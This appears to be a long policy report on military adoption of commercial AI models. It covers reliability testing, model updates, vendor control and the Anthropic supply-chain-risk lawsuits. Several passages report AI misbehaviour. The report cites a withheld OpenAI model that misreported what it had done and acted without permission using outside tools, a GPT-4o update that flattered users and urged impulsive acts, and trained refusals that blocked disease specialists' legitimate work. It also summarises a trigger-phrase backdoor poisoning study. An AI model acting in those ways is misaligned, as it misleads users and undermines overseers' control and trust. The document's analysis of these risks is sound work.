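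Language models have shown the same inconsistency in simulated military crises. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) repeatedly asked five models the same questions about what to do in a crisis, let them answer in their own words, and scored how far the answers differed in meaning. All five models gave inconsistent advice, and some of the recommended courses of action had almost nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the randomness in the model did.

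Those models are now old, but Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, found a similar problem in newer ones when he simulated 21 nuclear crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and far more aggressive in games with a deadline. A planner who had tried it only in open-ended games would have misjudged how it behaves. Neither study shows that a model gives worse advice than an officer would, and human players in war games also disagree with one another.

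According to the court's order, both sides in the Anthropic case accepted that language models can produce answers that diverge from their developers' goals, and that the risk is greater when a model works as an agent with little or no supervision.

### How many trials it takes

Since nobody can prove a model correct by reading it, a buyer has to rely on trials. Suppose the department wants to be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.9999 to the power *n*. The buyer needs enough trials to push that chance down to 5 percent:

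0.9999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs. The failure-free figure is roughly three divided by the failure rate. For a rate of 1 in 100, it is about 300 trials, roughly 100 more than the 197 tasks in the first operational test of MHS GENESIS.

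An expert also has to check the answers. At three minutes each, 30,000 answers would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. A department that spends up to $200 million on a single AI contract can afford this, but the test result applies only to the version tested.

GenAI.mil had processed 57 million prompts by May. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have meant about 5,700 failures, though most would have been harmless, such as a clumsy sentence in a job description.

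The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so asking the same question in 30,000 slightly different ways would not count. The result does not hold against an enemy, who will look for the input that makes the model fail rather than pick inputs at random.

### The argument for keeping commercial models out

The fullest case against military use of commercial models is *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), written by two researchers at the AI Now Institute and the president of the messaging service Signal. The paper focuses mainly on intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets. They argue that people who work on AI risk have paid too much attention to hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and too little to these existing uses.

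Khlaaf and colleagues start with training data, which developers collect from the web and from data brokers and which includes personal information about civilians. No buyer can trace all of it, and developers have been unable or unwilling to remove the personal information. That information is useful for surveillance and targeting, so a commercial model may link data gathered for advertising to a list of targets. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Israeli targeting systems in Gaza, such as Lavender, as a warning about error-prone predictions from personal data. They acknowledge that those systems were not general-purpose models, so the comparison is only an analogy.

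An outsider can sometimes recover parts of a model's training data or build a rough copy of the model by sending it many questions and studying its answers, without having the weights. Because military versions are based on models that anyone can use, an enemy could look for weaknesses in the civilian product and then try them on the military one. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial models altogether.

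They also want developers to test military AI against a specific claim that could turn out to be false, such as "This program finds nine out of ten trucks in satellite images of this quality." Engineers test other safety-critical systems this way, and Perry's performance specifications worked the same way. A general-purpose model comes with no such claim, because its selling point is that it can attempt nearly anything.

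The argument about personal data is a less convincing reason for the US military to avoid these models than the argument about attacks. An enemy can exploit the personal data in a commercial model whether or not the Pentagon uses that model, so the remedy would be to change what developers collect. The argument about attacks applies directly to military buyers and has grown stronger since 2024.

The best new evidence is about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents that will end up in a model's training data. Experts had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues,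 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish when the phrase appeared but otherwise work normally.

One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up a tiny part of the data, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes:

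420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

Anyone could publish 250 web pages, but an attacker cannot be sure that a developer will collect them or that its filters will miss them. The gibberish this attack produced is also fairly harmless. The study did not establish whether the attack works on larger models or can produce subtler behavior, such as writing insecure code. Even so, a model with this kind of trigger could pass all 30,000 trials described above if none of them contained the phrase. A poisoned model would also reach every customer that used it, just as the compromised SolarWinds update reached thousands of customers.

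Building a custom model would not remove the danger if its developers trained it on the same public text. Training it only on data the military controls would largely remove the danger, but the model would know much less about the world.

### The case for adoption

Officials who favor the models mostly point to the time they save. The Department of War says GenAI.mil has cut many tasks from months to days. Jacob Glassman, another research official, told DefenseScoop (2026) that the department had lost "some really, really good people" in its staff cuts, and presented GenAI.mil as a way for the remaining workforce to cope. A third official uses GenAI.mil for everything possible and refuses to look at a team member's work unless it has been through AI at least once.

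In the most specific example, an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to an inbox or to other programs. This suggests that the models are very useful but that the military version loses much of the benefit. These are all anecdotes from people who like the technology. The half million near-daily users are better evidence, since few people would keep using a tool that wasted their time.

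Civilian use is a good test of how well these models draft and summarize, since those tasks are much the same in an Army office as in an insurance company, but it provides little evidence of how well they identify a missile launcher. Supporters can point out that vast numbers of people use the models every day and complain when they fail. The Ballista researchers considered the same argument for operating systems and then found plenty of failures.

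Civilian sales also let outsiders test the models and publish the results, as Artificial Analysis does. Some database companies in the 1990s used their licenses to forbid this. Buyers of commercial models have far more public evidence about them than the department ever had about most of its custom software.

GenAI.mil offers models from three vendors, so a user can also ask one model to check another's answer. If two models were each wrong on 5 percent of questions and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.25 percent. But vendors train their models on much of the same public text, so the errors overlap, just as two Starlink terminals fail together when the network they share goes down.

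The last safeguard is the person who reads the answer. This works well when checking is much quicker than doing the work, as with a travel form or a summary of a short memo. It works less well for a summary of a thousand pages, because the reader would have to read them all to notice an omission. In October 2026 the department began a pilot that uses AI to help manage classified and other sensitive information, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). A reviewer in the pilot who approves a wrong suggestion could release a secret, and the department is using AI because people are not keeping up with the work.

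Defense and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. If the department kept such models out of combat everywhere, it would address much of the objection from Khlaaf and colleagues, who worry most about targeting. But the limit covers only GenAI.mil, and Maven also runs commercial models. In combat, Maven's users will have much less time to check an answer than someone drafting a job description.

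## Why an AI model is replaced rather than patched

A vendor can fix a fault in an operating system by rewriting the faulty lines and sending its customers a patch, but a language model has no such lines to rewrite. According to the undisputed facts in the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a Claude model cannot be updated like conventional software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.

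The order also describes a deployed Claude model as static. The model cannot degrade or change on its own, and Anthropic cannot reach the military's copy to alter it or shut it down. A copy that nobody is training cannot get worse as Anthropic introduces new data, which is the "drift" that Emil Michael had warned of in a March 2026 memorandum. The military is more likely to see unexpected changes in behavior when it installs the next model, or when it uses a model on a service that the vendor can change.

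### What people can still change after delivery

The quickest thing to change is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. It takes minutes to edit but affects every answer. In April 2026 Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. It added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Engineers later removed the instructions one line at a time while running a wider set of tests, and found that this line had lowered the score on one programming test by 3 percent. Anthropic withdrew the line after four days.

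An operator can also add a filter, a separate program that reads the questions or answers and blocks some of them. It works like the protective wrappers that the Ballista team proposed for operating systems. The filter doesn't change the model, which keeps making the same mistakes. If a model sometimes gives map references outside a training area, a filter can block those, but it will also block a correct answer about a neighboring area and let through a wrong reference inside the boundary.

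Engineers can patch the software around the model, which includes its search tools, its record of the conversation and the programs it uses as an agent, because this is ordinary code. A search tool can supply facts newer than the model's training data, but it will not stop the model from misreading what it finds.

Further training is the only one of these methods that changes the weights, and its effects are the hardest to contain. A toy model with two weights shows why. It estimates how much fuel a vehicle needs:

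fuel in liters = 2 × weight in tonnes + 0.3 × distance in kilometers

The estimate for a ten-tonne truck is too low, so an engineer raises the first weight from 2 to 3.

| Trip of 100 km | Fuel actually used | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, 10 tonnes | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Jeep, 2 tonnes | 34 | 34 | 36 |

The correction fixes the answer for the truck but makes the answer for the jeep wrong. A language model has billions of weights, so training can often find a correction that changes the other answers less. But nobody can list all the other answers, and the only way to find out which ones changed is to test the model again.

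Vendors call this kind of training an "update." OpenAI's GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, each involving further training. Customers were therefore using a series of different models under one product name.

### Changes to models that the vendor hosts

A copy of a model on a military network stays the same until someone installs another. When the vendor hosts the model, the vendor can change it or the software around it at any time, and customers may notice only because the answers are different. The best evidence of what can go wrong comes from vendors' own accounts of their civilian services.

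The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

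OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The automatic tests had good results, and a small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the test and trial results. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

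An agreeable model is a particular danger to a military staff. An officer who asks it to criticize a plan needs to hear the plan's weak points, but one who hears only praise has no obvious reason to complain.

Anthropic's trouble in August and September 2025 had nothing to do with training. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the machinery that runs the models:

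- One sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
- A wrong setting on one type of chip corrupted the text that three of the models produced.
- A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip, mishandled the step that picks out the likeliest next words.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first fault from 5 August to 4 September. For most of that month, users could not be sure whether the model was worse or they were unlucky. The three faults had different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Willison's programming blog post *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Claude often recovered from isolated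 mistakes, so the tests missed them. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at the conversations that had gone wrong.

The weights were the same before, during and after these faults. A static model, including a copy in a government cloud, can therefore behave differently if somebody changes the chips or software that run it. If the department tests only when a new model arrives, it will miss such faults. They are at least ordinary bugs, which engineers can find and fix. The programmer Mike Hearn, whom InfoQ quotes, thought the most interesting thing about Anthropic's account was the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks on individual pieces of code.

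Something similar happened in Claude Code in the spring of 2026. The instruction about length was the last of three changes. The first, on 4 March, reduced how long the model reasoned by default, because the longer setting sometimes made the screen seem frozen. Users said the tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The second, on 26 March, was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour away. A bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices.

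| Change | What users noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery and bad encouragement | About 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | Occasional poor answers | 30 days |
| Less thinking by default in Claude Code, March 2026 | Less intelligent work | 34 days |
| Reasoning cleared at every turn, March 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
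| Instruction to write less, April 2026 | Worse programming | 4 days |

The bug that cleared the reasoning got past human and automatic reviewers and several layers of tests. Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code, with enough of the surrounding code to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is a small piece of evidence for moving to newer models promptly, though the same account also contains evidence against hasty changes.

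These accounts are unusually frank, but both companies had reputations to repair, and Anthropic wanted to dispel the suspicion that it secretly makes its models worse to save money. The accounts probably understate the problem, because a vendor can explain only the faults that somebody noticed. Millions of civilians use these products and complain loudly, whereas an intelligence unit on a classified network has far fewer users and would have to notice the same faults and find their cause with much less help.

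### How to tell whether a model has got worse

The standard method is a regression test, in which the tester gives the old and new versions the same fixed set of questions with known answers and compares their scores. The department already does something similar before it approves a new Claude model. According to the court's order, evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behavior with earlier baselines and with human responses.

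The set has to be larger than most people would guess. Suppose the old version answers 95 percent of questions correctly and the new one 93 percent. The tester wants an 80 percent chance of noticing the drop, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of questions for each version is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200

The first two numbers come from the chosen error rates, the middle part measures how much the scores vary by chance, and 0.02 is the drop. With only 200 questions, the tester would notice the drop about 13 percent of the time.

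A drop of two points sounds small, but it means 40 percent more wrong answers, since the error rate goes from 5 to 7 percent. It can also hide a serious fault that affects only some users. Take a fault that hits 16 percent of requests, as Anthropic's did at its worst, and suppose it cuts accuracy on those requests to 82.5 percent:

84% × 95% + 16% × 82.5% = 93%

To catch it in the hour when it was worst, the tester would have had to ask all 2,200 questions within that hour.

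A tester can reduce the number of questions needed by giving both versions the same ones and looking only at those on which the versions differ. If the new version fails on 3 percent of all questions where the old one was right, and is right on 1 percent where the old one failed, about 780 questions are enough. This method requires the old version's answers, so the department should save them before a vendor withdraws the old model.

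This comparison also shows new errors that are hidden in the average score. Suppose the old version answers 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly, and the new one corrects 400 of the old mistakes but makes 300 new ones. The score rises to 9,600, but users now get 300 wrong answers on questions where they had learned to trust the model.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had an uneven profile of this sort. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but announced in September that it would not, because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy but had got worse in two other respects. It did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without permission,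 sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Those faults would be serious in a military agent that orders parts or moves files. Here the vendor's tests worked. In 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and after the sycophancy episode it promised to let such problems block a release. It appears to have kept that promise when it canceled the model. But OpenAI chose the standard, and a model that meets it may still be worse than its predecessor at a task only a military customer performs.

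This testing is not very expensive. At three minutes an answer, an expert can check 2,200 answers in 110 hours. If each of the three vendors on GenAI.mil releases six new models a year, checking them all would take 1,980 hours, or about one full-time job. Writing the questions is harder, because testers have to think of a behavior before they can measure it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had many tests, but none measured flattery.

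The department would also have to repeat the test regularly for a hosted model, since the model may change without notice. At the 5 percent significance level, a weekly test of an unchanged model will produce two or three false alarms a year, so the tester should run a second test before calling the vendor.

### Thirty days from release to use

In an AI strategy signed on 9 January, Hegseth told the Department of War's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). The ability to meet this deadline is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. He said he set the deadline because the department could not work with models that were months or years old.

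ChatGPT took much longer. The department announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The launch on 31 August came 203 days later, almost seven times the 30 days in the strategy.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the 30 days run from a model's public release and the 203 days from the announcement of a partnership. Much of the work also went into building a secure environment for the first time, which the next version of ChatGPT can reuse. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to the defense company Palantir said that installing a different model is simple. The slow part is the reviews before and after installation. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said in the same article that even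 installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Thirty days is enough for a regression test of 2,200 questions, but searching for rare failures takes more work. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 trials, and checking them would occupy about nine people for the whole month.

Hegseth made it clear that testing should give way to speed. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", with alignment meaning how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.

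There is a reasonable argument for this, since newer models can do more and an enemy may adopt them quickly. Hegseth also wrote that the models were becoming more robust every day, which would make a new one safer too, but that is doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues had found little improvement in the reliability of agents, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on honesty than its predecessor.

A 30-day deadline also sets no minimum wait. A department that installed each model on its release day would meet the deadline but have no experience from civilian use. OpenAI needed about two days of public use to recognize the sycophancy, and Anthropic needed about a month to deal with its first server fault. Waiting until near the end of the 30 days would therefore give the department a free trial by millions of people, though it would not reveal faults that appear only in military work.

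### When the vendor retires a model

The strongest argument for approving models quickly, which Hegseth did not make, is that vendors retire them. Running an old model ties up expensive chips, so vendors eventually remove it from their hosted services, and requests to it then fail. Suppose a vendor retires each model a year after its public release, including on its government cloud. A 203-day approval would leave the military 162 days to use the model, while a 30-day approval would leave 335.

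Models reach the government later than the public, so a single retirement date gives the government less time to use them. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* reports that GPT-5.4 reached federal users in June 2026 through Amazon's cloud services, including GovCloud, its separate cloud for government work. By late September, OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra and decided against releasing it. A customer who began a seven-month approval of GPT-5.4 that June would have finished in January 2027.

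A contract can set a later retirement date for a model on the government cloud, and a fixed copy on the military's own machines can keep running indefinitely. The Navy's old copies of Windows XP could also keep running, but Microsoft could still sell patches for them. A model vendor can only offer to train the old model further, which would produce a new model that needs testing like any other.

Replacing a model also means checking whatever people have built on top of it. If somebody spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, checking that it still worked with a new model, that would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. Many of those agents are probably experiments that nobody uses, but the owners of the rest will have to find the problems themselves.

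The removal of Claude has been the department's largest experience so far of replacing an AI model. On 5 March 2026 the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. About a tenth of the classified work had not moved by 10 September, 189 days later. A contract dispute led to the removal, but the practical work is much the same whenever an old model has to be replaced.

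Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and expected it to be slightly worse just after Claude was replaced. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to check, and they would keep checking for the same mistakes even though the new model made different ones. The most experienced users had the most to lose because they had developed the most elaborate ways of working around the old model.

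### Keeping the old model or taking the new one

A good patch removes a program's faults and changes little else. A military cannot get that kind of fix for a frontier AI model, so it has to choose between keeping an aging model whose faults it knows and switching to a new one whose faults it has yet to discover.

Keeping an old model in service carries its own risks. Its information stops when its training ends, so an analyst who asks about a new missile may get a confident answer about the previous one. Enemies can also learn its faults. If somebody publishes a way to trick the civilian version, the same method will probably work on the military copy until the department replaces it. A filter may block only the wording its developers thought of.

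The department can make the change less abrupt by running both models for a while. OpenAI resolved its 2025 trouble within days because it could return to the earlier GPT-4o. The Air Force could not do this with the 2010 GPS update. A fixed copy suits this approach if the contract lets the department keep the old weights and there are enough chips to run two models. The strategy also helps, because Hegseth told program managers to insist on open designs in which one component can replace another without the main contractor's help.

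How long to wait before switching to a new model should depend on the work. Users can see most mistakes in a travel form or a first draft, so they should get a better model immediately. An agent that orders spare parts without supervision should stay on the old model until the new one has passed a test on those same orders, and the old model should remain installed for some time afterward.

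## Vendor control over AI models in military systems

A department that tests every new model before installing it still depends on the company that trained the model. The company can control the model in four ways. It can write limits into the contract, usually through a usage policy. It can train the model to refuse some requests. It may have remote access to the customer's copy, which would let it change the copy or shut it off. It also decides what the next version will do.

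Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to name everyone at a protest. If only the contract forbids this, the model answers and the analyst has broken an agreement. If the vendor has trained the model to refuse, the analyst gets no names, even if the contract allows the request. A vendor with remote access could cut off the analyst while the model is answering. The model may also start refusing such requests after the department installs a newer version.

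Some of these controls give the customer more warning than others. Lawyers can read a contract before anyone signs it, and testers can find many of a model's refusals before installation, but a remote shutoff can come in the middle of a battle, as Starlink's reportedly did near Kherson. In 2026 all four kinds of control came up in a dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic, which two federal courts decided differently.

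### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic's terms for the military had always barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department did not at first consider these limits a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

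In the fall of 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth then extended the demand to all vendors in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which required officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

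In emails to Emil Michael, who was handling the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued from principle that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

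Hegseth saw the dispute as being about who makes military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes the same argument. It accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but says that a company that lets the military build its product into important systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

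Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to meet national security needs. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

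The formal designation followed on 3 March. The department sent two letters, each under a different law, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The 180-day removal order came on 5 March.

### What each side alleged and conceded

The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. The parties changed their positions during the lawsuits, and by the summer they disagreed about less than the public statements suggested.

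| Kind of control | The government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Alleged that limits stricter than the law amount to a veto | Agreed that it had set two limits, and denied seeking any say over operations |
| Trained behavior | Alleged that the vendor can alter the model's guardrails and weights | Agreed that it trains Claude's behavior, and said it had helped fix unwanted refusals |
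| Remote access | Alleged it in March, then stopped relying on it | Denied having any |
| The next version | Alleged that a new model could contain hidden changes | Agreed that it trains each version, but said the department tests them and decides when to install them |

The claim about remote access was the most alarming and the least supported. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that deployed copies of Claude are static and that the company cannot access them. Michael did not repeat the claim in his next declaration, a week later. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

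Anthropic conceded that it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not see how the department used Claude. The two limits were therefore promises by the customer, and the contract would not have stopped the model from answering an officer who ignored them. But the limits could still hinder an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role beyond the usage policy. Even so, officers who intended to honor the contract would have had to call Anthropic for an exception, possibly with very little time.

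Michael also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. He wrote that it raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. The opinion of the appeals court in Washington, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on an AI news site, mentions media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to this use of Claude, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

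The behavior trained into models received less attention than it deserved. The government's one documented example was a model's unintended refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The model's training suited the general public but not disease specialists, and a contract permitting all lawful uses would not have made the model answer.

By the summer, the government was arguing mainly that Anthropic might hide harmful changes in an updated version of Claude, a danger its lawyers called "model poisoning". They did not claim that the department's audit of the existing models had found any tampering.

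### Two courts and two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case, section 3252 of title 10, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that this covers secret attacks, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not one. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

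Lin based much of her reasoning on what officials did at the time. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, then called it a threat a few days later. On 4 March, two days after his memorandum, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal. Regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Lin added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

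On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in a case involving Anthropic and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this definition depends on Anthropic's actions and does not require a bad motive. Anthropic had no kill switch, but Katsas reasoned that it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that are never updated.

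*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes another passage in which Katsas found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered necessary and authorized. Defense News quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This describes a refusal trained into the model, which could happen without anyone at the vendor accessing the military's copy.

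| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| How Anthropic could interfere | No access to deployed copies, and the department tests new ones | By training each new version |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
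| Milder measures | No sign that Hegseth had considered any | A "clean break" was acceptable |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The rulings are easier to reconcile on the law than on the facts. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The two courts disagree outright about the government's motive, although they were judging different measures. Lin also reviewed the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, for which the government conceded it had no statutory basis. Those measures are much harder to explain as a disagreement over a contract term than the department's decision to remove Claude from its own supply chain.

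Katsas was right about the technology, since a vendor that trains every version has lasting influence over a customer who needs new ones. But OpenAI, Google and every other supplier have the same influence, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than its rivals. Anthropic differed in its stated refusal to support two uses. A company with such firm views could plausibly train them into its product one day, but the government had no evidence that Anthropic had done this secretly or planned to.

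Lin's opinion has its own technical weakness, because she relied on uncontested evidence that the department's testing could find vulnerabilities in a new model. Ordinary testing could easily miss a hidden trigger like the one in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues. The government might have supported this argument with evidence, but it offered none.

Lin also thought that the usual purchasing rules could have kept Anthropic out, including as a subcontractor. One rule she cited forbids contractors from giving a barred company a subcontract over $45,000. But that rule exempts COTS items, so it might not have stopped a contractor from building the ordinary commercial version of Claude into a military system. On this point, the department had a better reason to use a special law than Lin acknowledged.

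Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she read "manipulate" as requiring deception. In her view, the word did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's wording indicated a different kind of threat.

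On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The full court had not acted by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still listed as ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the designation under the 2018 law stays in force unless a court intervenes.

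### The migration away from Claude

The removal order gave the department a practical test of how hard it is to leave a vendor. About 90 percent of the classified work had moved by 10 September, 189 days after the order. At a steady pace the whole move would take:

189 days ÷ 0.9 = 210 days

By that estimate, the work would end on 1 October, consistent with the department's forecast at the time, though the last tenth of such a job is often the hardest. On 25 September Huamani wrote that the appeals court's ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude.

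Seven months is short compared with the Navy ship command's estimate of 36 months to leave Microsoft's cloud. The Navy would have had to rebuild its system. Engineers can often send the same request to a different language model, because these models take in text and return text.

The department also left under favorable conditions. It chose the deadline, other vendors wanted the business, and Claude kept working in the meantime. If a vendor stopped a hosted service without notice, its customer would have no model during the months it took to switch.

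The 90 percent figure counts the work that moved to the new models but does not show whether they do it as well. Users' opinions are hard to judge from the published remarks, because Michael, who reported that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT, had led the case against Anthropic, and the official who praised a paid Claude account was not making a like-for-like comparison. Nobody has published the cost of adapting instructions and habits to the new models.

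The dispute also affects companies that had no part in it. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude for both civilian and military work may find it simpler to drop the model than to prove the two uses are separate. Anthropic estimated that reinstating the San Francisco measures would cost it half or more of its revenue from clients connected with the department.

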